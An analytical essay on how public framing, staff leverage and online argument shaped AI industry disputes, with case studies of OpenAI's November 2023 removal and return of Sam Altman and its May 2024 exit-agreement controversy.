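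AI executives and investors seem to have shifted their focus from safety towards action in their longer essays. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) listed 19 of the most powerful people in AI and analysed 14 texts, two by each of the seven who had written most substantially about AI. He coded sentences for excessive faith in technology and for how the author handled concerns. The score counts codes per 1,000 words, gives double weight to the strongest, and subtracts points for sentences that lean the other way. In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that overrate efficiency (weight 1). That is three and two per 1,000 words, so the text scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 on those codes.

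Scores rose over time for five of the seven authors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went from slightly sceptical in 2020 to strongly enthusiastic in 2025. Thirteen of the fourteen texts acknowledged risks, and all thirteen then justified or managed them in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged none. Pérez-Urbina links the rise in scores to commercial competition, rivalry with China and the new American administration. Its vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety.

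Each person's trend is based on only two texts, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a difference between them may simply reflect a different audience. He excluded tweets, so Elon Musk, who had published no eligible essay, isn't among the seven. He gathered the texts in March 2025, too early to capture any response to the political backlash of 2026.

OpenAI's vocabulary has also changed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes how the company absorbed talk of ethics into talk of safety and alignment, and argues that this encouraged engineers, investors and partners to support the company. Readers can check the change in wording against OpenAI's statements, but only evidence about the investors could show whether it won them over.

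The camps disagree about more than the speed of AI development. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compared one text from each of three camps: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms to marginalised communities. The study examined what future each text presented as desirable, who would win and lose, how AI fitted into the history of technology, and how much room the text left for human choice.

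MIRI wants an international halt or strict controls because it believes everyone loses if a superintelligence has the wrong goals. Andreessen casts builders as heroes and regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when those systems work. Its position doesn't fall on a spectrum between the safety-concerned and accelerationist camps, and people who hold it may dislike both sides of a boardroom fight. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories narrow the range of policies governments consider. Comparing one manifesto per camp is enough to show how the stories differ, but not how governments used them.

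*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined whether AI optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about values, in which case new evidence would settle little. The study used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and founders have been interviewed. Language models broke down what guests said about AI into five types of premises (facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values), paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and identified where they conflicted. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservations about 196.

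On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy thinks a serious failure would leave no second chance.

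This fits poorly with the view of Kahan and his colleagues that disputes about risk are largely contests between cultural visions. Speakers do leave many values unstated, so the software had to infer more than 40% of the value premises. But the podcast's guests mostly discussed what AI will do rather than who should have power over it.

A frame may also lose part of its content as it spreads. Anthis and colleagues combined their interviews with 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. They found three main debates: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow down or speed up. They suggest that a warning such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may be shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Altman's 2023 statement that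 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If so, a warning can spread widely and still help those who want to speed up AI development.

Anthis and colleagues state that they did not measure the effects of frames. Their tweets also end on 20 April 2023, seven months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The dismissal appears only in their newspaper data, where "ousted" and "altman" are among the words closest to the topic of OpenAI.

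### Why posts alone cannot show influence

View counts are a poor guide to who read a post. On X, someone who scrolls past a post on a phone and again on a laptop adds two views without reading it. The people who matter most are also too few to noticeably change the count. If a post has ten million views and each of a company's 700 employees saw it once, their views make up 0.007% of the total. We therefore can't use the large view counts for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 to work out how many of his colleagues it persuaded.

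Post counts can also overstate how many people are taking part. *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (2026) counted 103 posts about AI and mathematics on that network in the week after an OpenAI release in October, but they came from only 28 people. Bots can inflate the numbers further, and ranking algorithms affect which posts people see. The platform's owner may not be neutral either. Musk, who owns X, co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018 after a power struggle. Fortune (2023) described him as "nonstop joking, laughing, and commenting about the situation" on X during the dispute over Altman.

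Choosing only famous cases creates a different error, because it can make online attention seem to cause success when it doesn't. If 100 campaigns against AI companies go viral and ten succeed, and ten of another 100 that stay obscure also succeed, going viral made no difference. But a writer who looks only at the ten viral successes will find a loud online argument before each one. Dyck and his co-authors avoided this error by taking their Russian cases from a bank's bulletin and looking up the press coverage afterwards. A study of AI disputes has to include campaigns that were widely noticed but failed.

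Some of the argument never enters public data. *The group chats that changed America*, by the journalist Ben Smith (Semafor, April 2025), describes private Signal and WhatsApp groups in which founders, investors and political commentators had been talking for years. Andreessen was among the most active members. Some groups used disappearing messages, but opinions formed in the chats later appeared on X and in podcasts.

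Twenty investors who post the same view within an hour may therefore be repeating one private conversation. Someone in that conversation may also pressure a director directly, without posting anything. Smith was writing mainly about politics, so his report shows that these channels exist but not whether they have decided a dispute at an AI company.

### Separating a frame from leverage

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case. The researcher writes down what each rival explanation predicts at each step, then looks for evidence that distinguishes between them. For example, if a board reverses a decision after an online outcry and a threat by staff to resign, there are at least three possible explanations.

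| | Posts persuaded the directors | Posts persuaded staff, whose threat moved the directors | Staff acted out of loyalty or for money, whatever people posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the directors waver | Before the threat | After the threat | After the threat |
| What they discuss in private | Whether they were wrong | How many people would leave | How many people would leave |
| When staff decide to leave | Irrelevant | After the posts reach them | Before the posts reach them, or without reading them |

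The middle explanation is easy to overlook. A frame and leverage can work together, since a frame may convince people to use the leverage they have. Evidence about the directors alone can't distinguish this explanation from the one on the right. That requires the staff's own messages, or interviews about when and why they signed.

Evidence also varies in strength. Suppose directors who changed their minds because of the posts had a 98% chance of having seen them first, and directors who yielded only to the threat had a 70% chance. Learning that the directors had seen the posts on X that weekend would then multiply the odds that the posts persuaded them by only 1.4, while learning that they hadn't would divide those odds by 15.

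A private message in which a director repeats the critics' account and proposes a reversal, sent before any threat, is strong evidence of persuasion, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it. If such a message would turn up in 20% of cases of persuasion and 1% of other cases, finding one multiplies the odds of persuasion by 20, while failing to find one lowers them by only about a fifth. These percentages are invented, and people would dispute them in a real case, but they show why "the board must have seen the backlash" is a weak argument.

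In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit within three days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Altman's reinstatement followed. The employees had a possible alternative employer, because Microsoft had announced a new research team under Altman. This order of events fits both explanations in which the threat moved the board, and the public evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

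An inaccurate frame can also have an effect. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), Emmett Shear, then OpenAI's interim chief executive, denied that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". If he was right, people who attributed the dismissal to a fight about safety were wrong, but their explanation could still have influenced who signed the letter.

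## The removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman, its chief executive and a fellow director. They were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. They left out the sixth director, the chairman Greg Brockman. Shareholders could not vote them out, because they sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business. OpenAI had also told investors that it might never make a profit. Few company boards have had such strong legal protection from public anger, but the directors agreed to Altman's return the following Tuesday.

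### Five days in November

The clock times below come from *OpenAI*, a compilation of facts that Zvi Mowshowitz published on the Monday. They are in Eastern time, three hours ahead of San Francisco.

| Time | Decisions | Public statements and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 Nov, 3:28pm | The board dismisses Altman on a video call and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive | OpenAI posts the board's statement; Brockman quits |
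| Sat 18 | A first deadline for the directors to resign passes | Reporters obtain an executive's memo to staff |
| Sun 19 | A second deadline passes; the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch | Altman posts a picture of his visitor's pass from OpenAI's offices |
| Mon 20, 2:53am | Microsoft agrees to hire Altman and Brockman | Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announces this on X |
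| Mon 20, 8:15am | Sutskever sides with staff against the board | He posts that he deeply regrets taking part |
| Tue 21 to Wed 22 | The board agrees to rehire Altman, and he returns | Shear posts that he is pleased |

OpenAI's (2023) announcement on the Friday gave one reason for Altman's removal, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. He quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) soon reported three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was told of the decision one minute before the announcement.

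On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, gave staff more of an explanation than the board had. He attributed the decision to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not to malfeasance or anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Fortune (2023) quotes him sympathising with colleagues who must be feeling "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear". His denial hurt the directors, because many people would have defended them if Altman had stolen money or hidden a dangerous model.

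Negotiations continued all weekend. According to press reports that Mowshowitz collected, the directors agreed in principle to resign, but the two sides could not agree on who would replace them or whether the old board would publicly clear Altman of wrongdoing. On Sunday, Murati and other executives invited Altman to the offices. That night the board told staff that it stood by its decision to remove him, and it hired Shear.

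Nadella posted on Monday that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team at Microsoft. The signatories of the staff letter that followed wrote that Microsoft had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee, which Nadella had not promised in his post. They told the directors "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and warned that they might leave "imminently" unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors, brought back Altman and Brockman, and resigned in full.

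By Monday morning, 505 of about 770 employees (66%) had signed the letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. The total later passed 700, or more than 90%. Murati's name came first and Sutskever's twelfth. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, note that Sutskever's signature was odd because he still sat on the board.

The signatories got most of what they wanted. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the letter had proposed as a director, became chairman. Former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers took the third seat. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer and that the board would commission an independent review. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at that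 point.

### Four accounts of the same firing

Within hours of the firing that Friday, at least two employees asked Sutskever at a staff meeting whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript reported by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. SiliconANGLE used "coup" in its headline. The technology reporter Kara Swisher called the firing a "badly managed coup de Sam" on X that night. Her posts, reproduced in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, also quoted someone who thought it was the right move.

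Some people called Altman's dismissal a coup, although a coup is normally an unlawful seizure of power and the directors had the legal right to dismiss him. They seem to have meant that OpenAI belonged, at least morally, to the people who had built it. Mowshowitz described this as the prevailing view online, where people thought it unacceptable to fire the man who had built the company or to endanger its value, whatever its legal structure.

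Sutskever told staff that he understood why they used the word but disagreed with it. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said. That mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that can reason as people do) benefits everyone. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that they were not ideal. Few people with large audiences defended the board in these terms, and by Monday Sutskever had stopped doing so.

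Other people on X blamed effective altruism. Toner and McCauley both had ties to the movement, and the accelerationists were already hostile to it. Critics argued that if effective altruists had seized the world's leading AI company and nearly destroyed it, nobody should trust them with power over AI again. Mowshowitz reported talk among investors and founders that the affair would permanently discredit all concern about AI safety. He added that they said something like this every week, but that this time the talk was far louder and more credible.

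The fourth account was that the directors were incompetent, whatever their motives. This was the main charge in the staff letter. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* similarly argued that the board had failed the institution, but asked whether the directors nonetheless had a point. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, wrote that the directors had "massively botched" the removal even if they had good reasons for it.

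The charge of incompetence spread well beyond people who disliked AI safety. It worked as a realignment in Kaplan's sense, because someone who thought AI might kill everyone could accept it without changing that view. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, posted that the board should resign. The letter's signatories praised the company's safety work and accused the directors of jeopardising it, without attacking the nonprofit's mission, so even an engineer who would never have signed a letter against effective altruism could sign it.

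Opinion on X differed from opinion on forums popular with effective altruists. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially all the investors, founders and financial commentators on X united to condemn the board. People worried about existential risk replied that OpenAI's founders had designed its structure for exactly this situation, and mostly withheld judgment on the decision because they didn't know the reasons for it. On the forums, some commenters called the firing grossly unprofessional, others wanted to wait for evidence, and at least one guessed that Sutskever, rather than the two directors with ties to the movement, had started it. As the board stayed silent, even some sympathetic commenters there began to lose patience.

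### What the board's silence cost

The board added almost nothing to its Friday announcement. In a Sunday message, the directors wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they again gave no example. Text messages in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) seem to show Murati telling Nadella that she was not putting her name on the message.

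Other people offered explanations for the removal. Reuters suggested that an internal research advance called Q*, which could apparently do basic mathematics, might have played a part. Several sources soon cast doubt on this, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). Willison (2023), a software engineer with a widely read blog, recommended an article in *The Atlantic* and thought it strongly supported the theory that the dispute was between getting products to market and doing cautious research.

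Within a day of Altman's removal, Axios' *OpenAI co-founders are owning their exit narrative with very few words* judged that he and Brockman were winning the public argument while saying very little. When other founders lost their companies, as Travis Kalanick did at Uber, the public usually knew of a scandal or financial failure. But OpenAI's board had not directly accused Altman of lying, and most people in Silicon Valley sided with him.

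The directors' silence also lost them support among people with power over the outcome. Nadella testified in 2026 that he couldn't get clear answers from them about the specifics and had wondered about "jealousies". He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Shear, the chief executive the board itself had chosen, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Staff complained in their letter that, despite many requests, the directors had "never provided any written evidence".

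Sutskever had compiled written evidence for the other directors in a 52-page memo with screenshots. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that most of the screenshots, perhaps all, had come from Murati. Both he and Murati signed a letter that criticised the board for producing nothing in writing. Most of the other signatories had probably never heard of the memo.

The directors didn't explain their silence that week, but later testimony suggests why they kept it. Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it to the other directors in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. That fear would also explain why the board warned almost nobody.

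Once the news was out, the directors needed Murati to tell staff what she had told them. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so and wouldn't serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, although she was best placed to do that. Mowshowitz noted that the directors might also face legal risk if they issued a statement clearing Altman, since they had just accused him of a lack of candour. Altman texted Murati about the possibility of "crazy lawsuits" against him.

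The directors also misjudged how people would react. Sutskever said he hadn't expected staff to feel strongly either way. Dyck and his co-authors found reversals where Russian managers had underestimated the press, and the OpenAI directors seem to have made a similar mistake about their employees. Their charge that Altman lacked candour could have appealed to accelerationists as well as safety researchers, but they gave no examples, so readers who knew and liked Altman had no reason to believe it.

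### What the witnesses said in 2026

A much fuller account came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk lost, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but most of the people involved testified under oath, and their private messages became public.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). She said that no single act had caused the firing and described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour. As part of that pattern, the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

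Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In his deposition, he said he had considered it for at least a year but waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

In her recorded testimony, Murati complained about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

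This testimony supports the reason the directors gave publicly in 2023 and is harder to reconcile with the theory of an effective altruist plot. Two directors with ties to the movement voted for the dismissal, but the complaint and much of the evidence came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Murati. Their role also weakens the common charge that people who had never built anything wrecked the company, since Sutskever and Murati had helped build it.

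The best evidence for the plot theory concerns what happened after the firing. Sutskever said in his deposition that the board held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under their leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner denied this on X, according to Marketing AI Institute, writing that she had not made the call happen and that the other directors had not supported a merger. Even on Sutskever's account, the talks ended almost immediately, and they don't show why the board dismissed Altman.

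The evidence changed the account of Murati's role more than anyone else's. In 2023 she looked like a loyal deputy who had fought to bring back her boss. Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and said she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati later defended her actions at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, saying that she had acted quickly once she saw that the decision might be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). A person can believe both that a chief executive is deceptive and that removing him in this way will destroy the company.

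Her 78 messages with Altman, sent over 14 hours from Sunday evening to Monday morning, show that he was involved in the staff campaign. He asked her whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter calling for his reinstatement, which she had been the first to sign. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want his "hand on agi". Nobody could have learned from the posts on X that the two were discussing the letter's timing, though the letter may still have expressed what staff sincerely wanted.

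The messages went viral for other reasons. People shared Murati's description of Shear as "rando twitch guy", among other lines, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reported that some people turned the texts into songs. Murati's reply to Altman, "Sam this is very bad", inspired "countless memes", according to Fortune (2026). The directors' account was now reaching a large audience, two and a half years after it could have helped them.

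### Was it a dispute about safety?

Reporters in 2023 mostly thought that a disagreement over AI safety led to Altman's removal. Victor and colleagues wrote that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Swisher's sources described a conflict between the pursuit of profit and speed on one side and the more cautious nonprofit on the other. The two people who spoke for the company that weekend, Lightcap in his memo and Shear in his first statement, both denied that safety was the reason.

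The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate why the old board had removed Altman. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board acted because of a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the directors and Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

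WilmerHale found fault with both sides. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its Friday statement had accurately described its reasons. But it also found that the board had moved too fast, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review warrants caution. Taylor and Summers, who chose the firm and oversaw its work, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. They then declared full confidence in him on the basis of the findings. But the review also found that the accusation against Altman accurately described the board's reasons, a conclusion that a review meant only to clear him would probably not have reached. The summary includes no finding on whether the accusation was true, and readers can't check the evidence.

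The trial evidence makes safety and trust look harder to separate. Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Big Technology identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no. Sutskever had accused Altman in his memo of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra.

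But Murati also testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had relied on her for the story about GPT-4 Turbo. He hadn't spoken to the executive whose opinion was in question, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "safety dispute" can mean two things. It can mean a disagreement about what risks to take, such as whether to release a model this month or after more tests. There is little evidence that the directors fired Altman over a decision of that kind, and WilmerHale found that they had not. It can also mean a dispute about whether the people responsible for safety can believe what the chief executive tells them, and Toner's testimony fits this meaning well. Directors who meet a few times a year can't test the models themselves. If the chief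 executive misinforms them about a safety review, they can't do the job the nonprofit exists to do, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

People arguing online overlooked this distinction. Accelerationists had reason to describe the firing as a fight over the speed of AI development, because they could then blame the safety camp for the chaos. Many safety advocates also assumed it was about speed, and some were glad of it. Neither side showed much interest in the less exciting claim that Altman had been withholding information from his board.

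### Why the board gave way

The posts on X don't seem to have persuaded the directors that they were wrong about Altman. By Sunday night, investors and founders had condemned them almost unanimously for two days. According to Murati's texts that night, the directors were still convinced of their decision and had explained all their reasons to her. They hired Shear and reaffirmed the dismissal in writing.

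Sutskever changed sides the next morning, after Microsoft's offer. According to Calcalist, he later testified that he had thought the company would be destroyed if he didn't. He also called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary". He doesn't appear to have changed his mind about Altman's honesty. In 2026 he was still saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal".

The directors may have wavered before anyone sent them the letter. Altman asked Murati why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and the press had reported that they had agreed in principle to resign. But by then Brockman and three researchers had already left and Nadella was pressing the board, so the directors may have noticed the threat of further departures before they received it in writing.

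Sutskever's explanation may not apply to the other board members. He recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that it would be consistent. Someone who believes a reckless AI company may be worse than none won't give way just because staff threaten to leave.

Microsoft's offer probably weakened that argument more than anything posted on X did. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to make commercial products from OpenAI's technology, and had supplied the supercomputers. If the staff moved there too, they could continue their work without a nonprofit overseeing them. Nadella testified that the technology would not simply disappear if OpenAI imploded. A director worried about safety might therefore have preferred a compromise, with a new independent board and a review, to an OpenAI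 with no staff. This is an inference from the incentives, since the testimony doesn't show what finally persuaded Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo.

The offer also gave staff the bargaining power Belfield described, because they now had somewhere else to work. Altman told them after his return that Microsoft had been ready to take everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", which suggests that the jobs were always the second choice. Nadella testified that he made the offer because he wanted to "hang on to the band" and stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

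A fall in Microsoft's share price probably did not force him to act. By Mowshowitz's figures, the shares fell about 1% after hours on Friday and had roughly recovered by Monday morning, although Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* says they plummeted on news of the firing.

Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been planning a share sale at an $86 billion valuation, due to close a few weeks later. Investors had offered to buy more than was for sale, but they might well have withdrawn if the company lost its chief executive and most of its researchers. The sale gave employees with shares a good reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty. Sutskever, who said he wasn't worried about his equity that weekend, held a stake worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

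The sale had been pending since before the firing, so it can't explain why support for the letter surged on Monday. It also gave each employee only a weak reason to sign. Suppose an employee would make $1 million from the sale if Altman returned and nothing if he didn't. If her signature raised the chance of his return by one in a thousand, signing would raise her expected earnings by $1,000. She might care much more about how colleagues would see her if she did or didn't sign.

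Peer pressure could therefore have mattered a great deal, because employees' loyalty was unusually visible. Hundreds joined an online campaign, posting hearts to support Altman's return, and many posted the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Several of the company's most senior executives were among the first names on the letter, so junior engineers who saw the list knew that senior managers had signed.

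The rise from 505 signatures to more than 700 fits a reputational cascade, in which the last people join because everyone else has. A simpler possibility is that some of the later signatories were asleep at first. The letter mentions Microsoft's new team, so the final version must date from after Nadella's post, which went up just before midnight in San Francisco. Whatever the reason for the rise, the signatures were strong evidence that staff might leave, but they were little help in judging whether Altman had been candid, because very few signatories had seen what the directors had seen.

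The online argument seems to have helped the employee revolt in two ways, though it probably didn't lead employees to see the firing as a coup, because some of them were already using that word at the Friday meeting. Employees were also among the most influential people posting, so the argument spread from staff to X as well as from X to staff.

On X, employees could see how many of their colleagues felt as they did. Executives evidently believed public messages could keep staff together. On Monday Murati asked Nadella to "please make a public statement soon" in support of the joint team, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

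The support on X also made Altman's alternatives more credible. Investors were publicly urging him to return or to start a new company and take the talent with him, and Axios predicted that he would have little trouble raising money. Nadella was trying to prevent such a company from forming, so the support may have encouraged Microsoft to make the offer that gave staff so much leverage. However, the same investors could have telephoned Nadella to make their case, and his reported testimony concerned departures and rivals rather than posts.

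The board would probably have lost even without X, though perhaps not in five days, because the staff would still have been angry and Microsoft would still have had a $13 billion investment to protect. Early that weekend, before the staff published their letter, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave Altman about an even chance of returning as chief executive.

At the time, CJR considered Altman's return a victory for the people who wanted faster AI development, though not a complete one, because he and Brockman had lost their board seats and faced an investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, on the day OpenAI announced the investigation's findings. Microsoft, which still had no vote on the board, had discussed possible directors with him. In a November 2023 text thread, its chief technology officer gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google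 Cloud, according to GeekWire.

After the review, the board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline might bring complaints to future directors sooner, but it would not have solved the problem in 2023, which was that the two executives who had supplied the directors' evidence signed the letter demanding that the directors resign.

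## OpenAI's exit agreements and the departures of May 2024

Six months after Altman's return, the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned within hours of each other. That week, critics complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of products, and that it made departing staff promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI gave way on the second complaint in six days but changed very little in response to the first.

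### What departing staff had to sign

Many OpenAI employees earned more in profit participation units, which work much like shares, than in salary. The paperwork they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including the vested units they had already earned. In posts collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, explained that a general release is normally just an agreement to drop legal claims. Even a careful reader might have seen nothing alarming in the paperwork.

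The release that OpenAI gave to departing employees went much further. Anyone who signed it promised never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information, and never to reveal that they had made the promise. Telling a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor could have been a breach. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign. Even those who signed could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI organised, and OpenAI could choose who took part.

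OpenAI has said it never cancelled anyone's vested units, but the threat of cancellation could silence people anyway. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in units and sees a 10% chance that the company would cancel them over one critical post. Posting it would cost her $200,000 on average. If everyone reasons this way, everyone signs and OpenAI never has to carry out the threat. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody who had refused to sign before Daniel Kokotajlo.

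Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. By refusing to sign the exit agreement, he put at risk nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. His refusal was a costly signal, a statement made credible by what the speaker gives up. It showed that he believed what he said about OpenAI, whether or not he was right.

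### Two complaints in one week

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". His co-leader, Jan Leike, followed within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Leike's full announcement was "I resigned."

Jan Leike explained his departure on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Lichtenberg, this post received 6.1 million views. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved his team, Superalignment (Goldman, 2024).

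Piper's first report on the exit agreements also came out that Friday, and Willison (2024) quoted its central passage on his blog within hours. That afternoon, Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, called the practice "sketchy and sleazy" and asked whether anyone could confirm it. By evening, several former employees had confirmed it. Chintala was adding evidence of his own, unlike most people who join a cascade.

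Some readers thought the agreements were normal. One wrote that every company he had worked for put a non-disparagement clause in the offer letter. Piper replied that it was more ethical to disclose a clause with a job offer than to surprise people with it as they left and make them sign to keep pay they had already earned. TikTok was the only other major company she had found doing anything similar. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the secrecy clause was fairly standard but called the whole arrangement "absolutely outrageous behaviour".

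Altman apologised on X on Saturday afternoon. He said that OpenAI would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. He added that staff had been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month and that any worried former employee could contact him. Many of the former employees Piper interviewed were afraid of him, so that offer was a poor remedy. Three days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) still quoted people who wouldn't give their names because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

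On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. He had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested he had known about these powers. His signature is weaker evidence than Gizmodo implied, since chief executives sign long papers that lawyers have drafted. But Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in an April 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the company's practices. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

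Altman and two other executives took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on the day the documents came out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it. The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

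### Why OpenAI gave way on the contract

Anyone could read the clause in OpenAI's exit agreements, but to accept Leike's complaint, readers had to trust his judgment about how much safety work was enough. Few of them could see what his team had asked for or received.

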